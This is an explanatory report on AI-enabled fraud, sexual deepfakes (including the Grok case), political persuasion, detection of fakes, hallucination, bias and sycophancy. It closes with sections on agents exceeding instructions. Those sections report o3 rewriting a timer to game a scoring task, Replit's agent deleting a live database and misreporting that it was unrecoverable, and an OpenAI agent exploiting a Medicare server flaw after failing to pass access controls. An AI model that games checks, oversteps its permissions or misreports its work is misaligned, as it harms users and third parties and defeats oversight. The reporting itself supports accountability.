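Heiding and Lermen then tested older people, whom fraudsters often target. They sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California, after getting around the models' refusals to write some of the emails. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked a link in at least one email, and nobody lost money. The trial had no comparison group that received emails written by people, so it shows that AI-written phishing can deceive older people, but not that it does so better than phishing written by people. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful than usual.

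*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, covering 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. Software searched the web for each employee's email address, summarised what it found and wrote a matching email, for about three cents per person. These emails drew clicks from 10.0% of recipients, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by AI and 4.1% for one written by a person. AI therefore gave no advantage in wording a mass email, and the gain came from personalisation. A senior researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 targets drew clicks from 24.2%. At those rates, each click cost about 30 cents with the software and took almost half an hour of work by hand.

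Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by AI nearly triples the click rate, but that probably overstates its effect. Nearly half the staff had no public information online, so they could receive only generic emails, and they were less inclined to click. Among staff with public information, click rates for generic emails ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the email and on how much information about them was online. Against those figures, personalisation comes closer to doubling the click rate. Staff with the longest online profiles were the least likely to fall for a personalised email, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

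None of these percentages predicts how often a real attack succeeds. The German university had warned its staff about phishing a week earlier, which would lower the rate, and had set its spam filter to let the emails through, which would raise it. Someone who clicks a link also may not go on to make a payment. On the other hand, the models were modest by the standards of late 2026. The 2024 trial used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the German trial generated its personalised emails with open-weight models that a small group of criminals could run on its own computers.

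### What the loss figures cover

The FBI received just over a million complaints about internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Its annual report has a section on AI for the first time, which lists 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
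| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All internet crime, including types not listed | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

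In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payment. Investment fraud accounts for about 70% of the AI-related losses. Distress scams, which feature in many news stories about voice cloning, account for a little over $5 million, well under 1% of the total.

The AI-related share depends on what victims noticed. In remarks quoted by Shadow AI Watch, the FBI told the news site The Register that it identifies these complaints from victims' statements and the keywords they use, and that the true number could be higher. Somebody who receives fluent messages from a scammer cannot know that ChatGPT wrote them. If the daily use of ChatGPT that insiders describe is typical, AI probably played some part in far more than 2% of romance fraud. The keywords could also inflate the count for investment fraud, because a victim of a fake fund that advertised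 "AI trading" might well mention AI even if the fraudsters never used it.

One prosecution suggests that the FBI may be undercounting AI-related losses by a wide margin. New York prosecutors say three defendants stole $129 million by imitating executives, which is more than four times the AI-related losses to business email compromise that the FBI recorded for all of 2025. The charges are still unproven, and the two figures may cover different years and countries.

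Older people bear much of the loss from fraud, though the figures show little sign that AI has changed their share. Complainants aged 60 and over suffered 39% of AI-related losses, compared with 37% of losses overall.

Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) puts reported scams at a record $15.9 billion and mentions estimates of more than $500 billion a year. Both figures cover scams of every kind and don't separate out those that involved AI.

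The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, as beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports. The estimate is based on FBI data, and both figures are about seven times the FBI's. The federation seems to have scaled up AI-related and other losses by the same factor to account for victims who never file a complaint. If so, the $6.3 billion figure provides no new evidence about how often fraudsters use AI.

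### How AI companies find fraudulent accounts

A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for fraud among its customers. Software scans requests and answers for signs of abuse, and investigators then examine how the account's owner pays, where they log in from, and which other accounts behave the same way. The company can close linked accounts together and share its findings with other platforms or the police. Heiding and Lermen note that by late 2025 OpenAI had reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks, not all of them involved in fraud, and that Anthropic had described similar work. They consider these voluntary efforts inconsistent across companies and suggest making them a legal duty.

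Investigators need to see the whole account because single messages reveal so little. Gressel and colleagues put romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, and none flagged any of the conversations. A request to make a Spanish message sound warmer looks the same whether it comes from a scammer or from someone writing to a partner, so a filter strict enough to stop the scammer would also stop the legitimate user.

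The interviews suggest that investigators might look for accounts that paste in long chats with strangers many times a day, as scam workers do. They might also look for nearly identical requests from dozens of accounts, because some managers hand out prompts that have worked well. But 30 of the 34 insiders said that workers reached ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location.

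A company's published count of bans covers only the accounts it found. If the count rises, there may be more fraud or better detection, and an outsider can't tell which. The company sees the messages but rarely the payments, so it usually doesn't know whether a banned user had stolen anything. It also can't follow a user who opens a new account elsewhere or switches to an open-weight model. Czybik and colleagues used open-weight models to generate their personalised emails because they assumed that a careful attacker would avoid commercial services.

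### Has AI changed who does the work?

Heiding and Lermen write that language models are "fundamentally transforming fraud economics" because they remove language barriers and can hold long conversations with many victims at once. The phishing trials support this claim for fraud that needs only a short message. The evidence is mixed for romance-baiting and similar investment frauds, which take far more money.

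These frauds still depend on large workforces. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87% of them only contacted victims and won their trust. That work seems well suited to a language model because it is scripted and happens almost entirely in text. Fewer than 35% of the insiders they asked about AI described trials of automation, such as generated greetings or one worker answering several victims at once with a model's help. None reported a system that ran the trust-building stage by itself. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model.

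To test whether a model could do the job, the same researchers had volunteers chat on WhatsApp for a week with two partners, a human and an AI agent that passed for human. The agent made small typing errors, waited before it answered and went offline at night. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46%) did so for the AI and about four (18%) for the human. The volunteers also rated the AI as more trustworthy and sent it most of their messages.

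The trial makes it plausible that a model can win a stranger's trust, but it is weak evidence that models do it better than professional scammers. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who chatted as part of their jobs. The two partners also recommended different apps, one for puzzles and one for productivity. The volunteers had agreed to talk to both partners every day, whereas a real scammer has to keep a stranger interested without that agreement.

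On the evidence up to 2025, AI has made scam workers more productive and let them work in more languages, but it has not replaced them. The case that AI has transformed fraud is stronger for impersonation, because no number of workers could have produced the voice of Del Mastro's daughter or filled a video call with an Arup employee's colleagues. The cost comparison may be out of date, since models have become cheaper and better at long tasks since the interviews ended. Gressel and colleagues expect the early stages of scams to become fully automated, partly because of pressure from the police. A compound with hundreds of captive workers is hard to hide, and a raid can free people who are willing to testify. If software handled most of the conversations, the few specialists who take the payments could work from almost anywhere.

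## Sexual images and political deception

A sexual deepfake can hurt the person it shows even when every viewer knows it is fake, because the humiliation does not depend on deceiving anyone. Political fakes are closer to fraud, which succeeds only if the victim believes the fake. A false video of a candidate usually achieves little unless some voters think it is real. Tools that identify images as artificial may therefore help voters, but they do much less for people shown in sexual deepfakes.

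### How a photograph becomes a sexual image

An image editor built on a generative model takes a picture and an instruction, and produces a new picture that keeps some parts of the original and replaces others. If the instruction is to undress somebody, the software keeps the face and the surroundings, and uses patterns learned from other pictures to invent a body that suits the pose and the light. The result doesn't show the person's actual body, but the face is real, so anyone who knows the person will recognise them.

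A "nudify" service is an application that lets people with no technical skill perform this one operation. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reports that a customer needs only an email address and an ordinary portrait, and that the first few images are free. Almost any portrait on the internet will work, so people can become victims even if they have never taken or sent an intimate photograph.

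Many of these services run on open-weight models because the big commercial image generators mostly block such requests. An operator can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, train it further on sexual images and charge for access.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models that had been adapted to depict particular individuals, 96% of them women. People had downloaded these variants nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Some of those downloads will have led to harmless pictures or to none, so the figure measures how easy the tools are to get rather than how often people abuse them.

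The services still need websites, customers and a way to take payment, and it may be easier to interfere with these than with the models. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars to have duties of their own. They also want search engines to remove all results for domains that the authorities have seized.

### Who is harmed

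Women and girls make up most of the known victims. In an audit published in October 2026, Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs). They found 50 MEPs "depicted in or associated with" such pornography, of whom four were men and 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

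"Associated with" includes several kinds of finding. Only eight MEPs, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were online at the time, or roughly 3% of the women in the Parliament. For 22 members, a biography or portrait appeared on a "gateway" page beside a link to a nudify tool. Such a page invites visitors to make an image but does not prove that anyone did. For 37 members, the search index held records whose content was gone or had perhaps never existed, since some sites use politicians' names just to attract traffic. A member could fall into several groups. However, a search by name misses images posted without the person's name and does not cover private chats.

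For people outside politics, the evidence comes mainly from surveys. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About one in 17 said somebody had made a deepfake nude of them, and one in eight knew someone it had happened to. In February 2026 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimated from surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. Both sets of figures depend on what young people know and are willing to report. The countries and questions also differ too much for a comparison to show a trend.

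### The Grok case

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceX Super Intelligence. It also operates inside X, Musk's social network, where users can address it in a public post and get a public reply. The events of the winter of 2025–26 therefore differed from the trade in nudify apps, because Grok could both make an image and publish it.

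Grok's tools for generating and editing images became available to all users in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Users began asking the chatbot to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among the people depicted in the images, which were made from ordinary photos posted online.

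Several groups tried to measure the wave:

- The research organisation AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. As Computer Weekly reports, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women.
- The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.
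- Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, on the strength of the same group's research.

The campaign group extrapolated the last number from a random sample. It counted sexualised images that appeared to show children, which may not all meet a legal definition of abuse material. "Minimal attire" also includes swimwear. Even if these estimates are far too high, Grok still made a very large number of images. At 1.8 million in nine days, it was producing more than 8,000 an hour.

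X's safety account first warned that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face consequences, in a statement quoted by Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. Grok then limited image generation and editing to paying users, which in Virginia's view "simply made that generation profitable". By 15 January X had said that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying users. Quartz notes that X was blocking these edits by location, in places where they are illegal, so the tool could evidently still make them.

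The measures did not end the problem. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok's own website, and that guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly. This finding gives little indication of how many new images users were making by then. SpaceX evidently did not consider the matter closed, since it put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents.

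### The proceedings

Ofcom, the UK regulator for communications and online safety, acted first. It contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). The investigation targets X because the British statute covers services on which users share content with one another but leaves out some chatbots. *X marks the spot*, by the London law firm Macfarlanes, concludes that Ofcom cannot directly investigate xAI, the company that builds the tool.

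Ofcom has since narrowed the investigation. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, explains that the regulator found accounts without an age check could reach age-restricted pornography on X in certain circumstances. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom set aside, without making findings, the part of the case about children seeing harmful material. It is now concentrating on the part about illegal content, which covers the Grok images.

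The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection authority, can act against X and xAI because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data. The ICO (2026) is examining whether the companies used such data lawfully and built suitable safeguards into Grok's design. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a similar inquiry into X in February on behalf of people in the EU.

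The European Commission's case rests on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), X should have sent the Commission a separate risk report on Grok's functions before deploying them, if they critically changed the platform's risks. The Commission may impose measures while the case runs and could accept binding promises from X, as Bellissens (2026) notes in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*.

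In the United States, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, and more than 30 attorneys general jointly alleged that Grok made abuse easy. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued several Musk companies under consumer protection law, alleging that the companies had misrepresented their safeguards.

| Authority | Opened in 2026 | Main question | Highest penalty | State in early December 2026 |
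|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January | Did X assess and limit the risk of illegal content? | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | Open; no provisional decision as of 14 October, with an update due this year |
| European Commission | 26 January | Did X assess Grok's risks before deployment, and limit them? | 6% of worldwide turnover | Open |
| ICO | 3 February | Did X and xAI use personal data lawfully and design in safeguards? | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | No outcome announced |
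| Virginia and Oregon | 23 November | Did the companies mislead consumers about safeguards? | $2,500 for each wilful violation (Virginia) | Recently filed |

Victims have also gone to court. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament whom Grok users had depicted in sexualised images, asked the High Court in July to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026). Unlike a fine, such an order would require xAI to change the product.

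### Bad actors or a bad design?

The company holds users responsible for these events. In the statement that Rankin quotes, it calls the images abhorrent, says that "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool and that it promptly tightened protections, and wants the individuals prosecuted. The company is partly right. Users chose to ask Grok to undress strangers, and anyone who did so knowing that the woman had not agreed was committing misuse by any definition used so far, regardless of what the company did.

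Regulators ask whether the company assessed the risk before it released the feature. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports to the Commission and found that none of them assessed Grok, although the chatbot was part of the platform. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

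The American states go further and treat the weak safeguards as a choice. Virginia alleges in its complaint that xAI marketed a "spicy mode". It also alleges that Grok's published system prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone under age. Most major developers, according to the complaint, had designed their products to refuse requests for sexual images. These allegations are drawn largely from press investigations, and no court has tested them. An instruction to assume good intent also has an innocent use, since it stops a chatbot from lecturing people who ask ordinary questions, but it is harder to defend in a tool that edits photographs of strangers.

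The three sorting questions give fairly clear answers, except on whether the model did what its developer said it should. In a large share of the cases, someone intended the harm or at least knowingly violated another person's rights. But xAI had advertised a chatbot that would do what others refused to, while its usage policy banned pornographic depictions of real people. The case was misuse without failure if Grok is judged by the advertising, but the safeguards also failed if it is judged by the policy. There is less room for argument after 15 January, because X had announced that Grok would not put real people into revealing clothing. Whenever a user still got it to do so, the model or its filters had also failed.

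Most of the harm would have been prevented if the editing tool had refused to undress people in uploaded photographs, or if it had not been released until someone had tested it for the obvious abuses. Prosecuting users might deter some of them, but no police force can investigate 8,000 images an hour. xAI and X controlled the changes most likely to have worked, but the case was still mass misuse rather than a model failure. The regulators' question about risk assessment fits it better than a search for a defect would.

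X assessed the risk of child abuse material as low, and it might have given the same rating even if its report had covered Grok. Vergnolle wants the Commission to specify clearly which integrated services a platform must include in its risk assessment. Someone would also have to check whether the ratings are believable.

### Political persuasion in experiments

People can use AI for political deception by having a chatbot argue with voters one at a time or by publishing a fake recording of a politician. Researchers have measured the effects of chatbots mostly in experiments, while what is known about fake recordings comes mostly from real elections.

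*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 people in the UK talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. One widely used commercial model shifted opinion by about 12 percentage points.

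Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and instructing it to use particular strategies raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added very little. The more persuasive models made more factual claims, and the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A campaigner who tunes a model to persuade may therefore get falsehoods without asking for any. Those falsehoods would be a model failure within a campaign that may be legal.

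A twelve-point shift on an agreement scale does not mean that 12% of voters change sides. People had no firm view on many of the issues, and opinions about well-known candidates move less. *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports that, before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland the effects were closer to ten points. The participants in all these experiments had also agreed to sit through the conversation, which campaigns have trouble getting undecided voters to do.

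### Deepfakes in real elections

AI-made fakes appear to have had limited spread in elections so far. Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for AI, found 27 that went viral during the British, French and European elections of 2024. They saw no sign that any had changed a result. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found no intention to deceive in half of the cases they studied from around the world. They argue that most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI.

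These counts do not contradict the experiments. They cover only fakes that became visible, so they leave out persuasive private conversations with chatbots. They also predate the video generators of 2025 and 2026. A finding of "no sign of an effect" is weak because nobody can rerun an election without the fake.

A worryingly convincing fake video appeared on Facebook a few days before Ireland's presidential election of October 2025. It imitated a news bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, and included copies of its journalists. It showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, announcing her withdrawal, and included a false report that the vote would not go ahead. People viewed it nearly 30,000 times before Meta, Facebook's owner, removed it some hours later. Connolly called it a disgraceful attempt to mislead voters. She won the election with 63% of the vote.

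The margin was too wide for the video to have decided the election, but it may still have had an effect, since supporters who believed it had a reason to stay at home. In a close race, that could have changed the result. The forger only needed voters to believe a false claim for two or three days, and did not need to change their opinion of Connolly. Laboratory measures of persuasion are of little use for judging that kind of deception, and the speed of the correction probably matters more than the quality of the fake.

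### What can identify a fake

Four techniques are in use, and they read different things.

A watermark is a faint pattern that a generator adds to an image's pixels or a text's word choices so that a matching detector can find it. The detector can't identify AI-generated files that were never watermarked. People who run an open-weight model can usually switch the watermark off, and others can damage it by altering the file. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, added noise to watermarked images and had another model reconstruct them. This removed 93% to 99% of the watermarks from one scheme designed to be robust.

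Signed provenance data is a record of where a file came from and what happened to it, which a camera or editing program attaches with a cryptographic signature. If the file is changed later, it no longer matches the record. The record is easy to lose, because a screenshot does not carry it over and many platforms drop it on upload. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with this data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, in a description they had to open. Most genuine pictures have no provenance record, so a missing one does not show that a picture is fake.

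Deepfake detectors need no cooperation from the person who made the file. They are models trained on real and fake examples to spot traces of generation, such as odd textures or a mismatch between lips and sound. They do worse on compressed or cropped files and on output from generators missing from their training data. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected fakes that had circulated online. Open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on these than on older test sets, using the standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of human forensic analysts.

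When fakes are rare, even a good detector can be wrong about most of the images it flags. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the real images. It will flag 90 fakes and 990 real images, so 11 out of every 12 flags will be wrong. That may be tolerable if a person checks each flagged image, but a platform could hardly delete images based on the detector alone.

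Image matching finds copies of known images. Software reduces each known image to a short fingerprint, which stays nearly the same after small changes, and checks new uploads against a list of these fingerprints. It works on both real and generated images, so it suits sexual images best, since the victim wants the picture removed either way. Ofcom reports that services that people had used to distribute child abuse material have introduced matching after its enforcement work. But a new image has no fingerprint on the list, so matching could not have stopped the first posting of any image Grok made. Deliberate alterations can also defeat matching. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2022) were able to alter more than 99.9% of test images so that matching missed them, while they looked much the same to a person.

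Even if one of these techniques works and a platform labels an item as AI-made, the label may not make the item less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the text, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The arguments moved opinion by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the AI label did not significantly reduce the effect.

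This is not very surprising, since an argument is no worse because a machine wrote it. A fake news bulletin persuades people only if they believe RTÉ broadcast it, so a label ought to help more there, though how much more is uncertain. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing, with a warning that it was fake, and the confession still influenced many viewers who believed the warning. The Facebook account that posted the Irish video was named "RTÉ News AI", which was itself a hint that the video was fake.

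## Errors and unintended actions by the model

A model can cause harm even when everyone involved acts in good faith. A user may ask an ordinary question or set an ordinary task and get a false or biased answer, a reply that makes an ill person worse, or an action that nobody requested. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may do little for the others.

### Why models invent facts

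In the first stage of training, a language model learns to continue text plausibly. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday from patterns. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that errors on such facts should be expected. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

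Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a nonzero probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than answering "I don't know". Developers who want high scores therefore end up with models that guess. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

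They propose choosing a confidence threshold *t*, telling the model what it is, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A guess then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and guessing pays only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. The model still needs a realistic estimate of its own chances.

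OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show that the scoring method can change which model ranks higher. In 2025 its o4-mini model answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model ranks higher if only correct answers count. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, the older model would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4. The questions were chosen for their difficulty, so neither error rate applies to everyday use.

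### False citations in court

Gunnarsson's invented tribunal decisions were errors of this kind, and courts now see many like them. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It held more than 700 by the end of 2025, when he was adding a few cases a day. At that pace the total would now be well above 1,000. The database leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer withdrew before a judge mentioned them. The number of cases can also rise while models improve, because more people use them to write court papers.

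Professional reports contain the same errors. The AI Incident Database's page *General public of Australia* lists a $439,000 report by the consultancy Deloitte for the Australian employment department. In August 2025, academics reportedly found that it cited works that did not exist and misattributed a quotation from a court judgment. The report dealt with welfare compliance, where a false statement of the law could affect people who never saw the report.

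### Biased output

A model trained on human writing learns the associations in it, including ones the writers would not defend. The model's output can be biased even if every sentence in it is defensible, which makes bias harder to spot than an invented case.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested whether models summarise care notes differently for men and women. The study used real case notes on 617 older people from an English council's social care service, with a second version of each set in which only the person's gender was changed. Several models summarised both versions, producing almost 30,000 pairs of summaries to compare. Google's Gemma model used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men. In one pair, the man was described as an 84-year-old with a complex medical history and poor mobility, while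 the woman was described as independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no comparable difference, so this bias isn't inevitable.

Councils allocate care according to need, so women could receive less care if social workers relied on summaries like Gemma's. The study did not follow actual decisions. A social worker who reads a single summary of a client has nothing to compare it with, which may be another reason incident databases contain so few cases of bias.

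Attempts to correct bias can cause new errors. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it had depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as racially diverse. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

### Harmful replies to vulnerable users

Developers refine chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people like, and people tend to like agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants still rated the flattering answers as better. For most users, excessive agreement means bad advice about a quarrel, but it can also remove a reason for someone with a delusion to doubt that delusion.

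In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made its GPT-4o model more prone to flattery. An update gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the part of the training that had limited it. The model began to praise poor ideas and validate users' anger. The update had passed the company's standard tests, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update after three days.

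The most serious cases involve suicide. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege in a lawsuit that the chatbot encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be partly true, since the company has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

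In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively. These figures don't show that the product harmed them. On a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI judged that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version.

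### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The model chooses an action, such as opening a web page or running a command, and other software performs it. The model then uses the result to choose the next action. A mistaken action can therefore take effect before anyone has reviewed it.

Instructions rarely list everything an agent should leave alone, and training rewards it for finishing the task. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government cyber security and intelligence agency, warns that agents may find shortcuts that technically achieve an objective. ASD (2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

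How often models cheat depends heavily on the task. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and 30% of runs on another, where it could see more of how the scoring worked. In one case it was supposed to make a program faster and instead rewrote the timer. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time, so explaining the user's wishes more clearly might not have helped.

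The best-known accident with a coding agent happened in July 2025, when Replit's agent wiped the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building with it. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

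A year later, there were similar complaints about a much more capable model. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, says multiple developers reported such deletions, which OpenAI had warned might happen.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. OpenAI says the model should have answered from published statistics (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*).

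The agent had trouble finding the figure. It tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a public website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, quotes OpenAI's description of what followed. The agent found that the site's server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It used this flaw to read internal program files and settings, list other files, and write a small test file to the server.

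Nobody at OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach at the time. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI began to review billions of earlier training and test runs. By 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare breach. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

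Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. In the transcript, *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), he summarised the agent's conduct: "Didn't accept no for an answer, if you like." He called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and said he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken far too long to report it. Albanese set up a taskforce and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. He also said there was no evidence that the breach had affected any individual.

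Four days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response. It maintained that the model had been looking for the original statistic throughout. It also disclosed activity at three other Australian public bodies, including a Victorian health agency whose reporting system the agents had queried with an exposed access key. OpenAI had found no sign that its models had read anyone's medical records. The September email had said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

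OpenAI said it had tightened network restrictions and expanded monitoring. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in October. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company disclosed four more incidents that month and rated two of them "critical".

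The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, finds that OpenAI's first disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method, but calls the company's later cooperation constructive. It also finds that the government's procedures for malicious cyberattacks were good but were not designed to identify an incident of this kind. By November the government was planning mandatory reporting and a regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

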